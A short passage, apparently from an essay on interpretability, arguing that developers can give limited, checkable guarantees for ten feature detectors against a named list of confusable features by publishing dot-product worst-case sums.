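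The impossibility argument is strong against a demand to cover every feature and every combination, but much weaker against a guarantee for ten detectors and a named list of confusable features. That guarantee needs only ten rows of dot products and modest changes to the readouts. A developer can provide it now for the directions in its dictionary, and can publish each detector's worst-case sum even when the sum is too large for the detector to pass.
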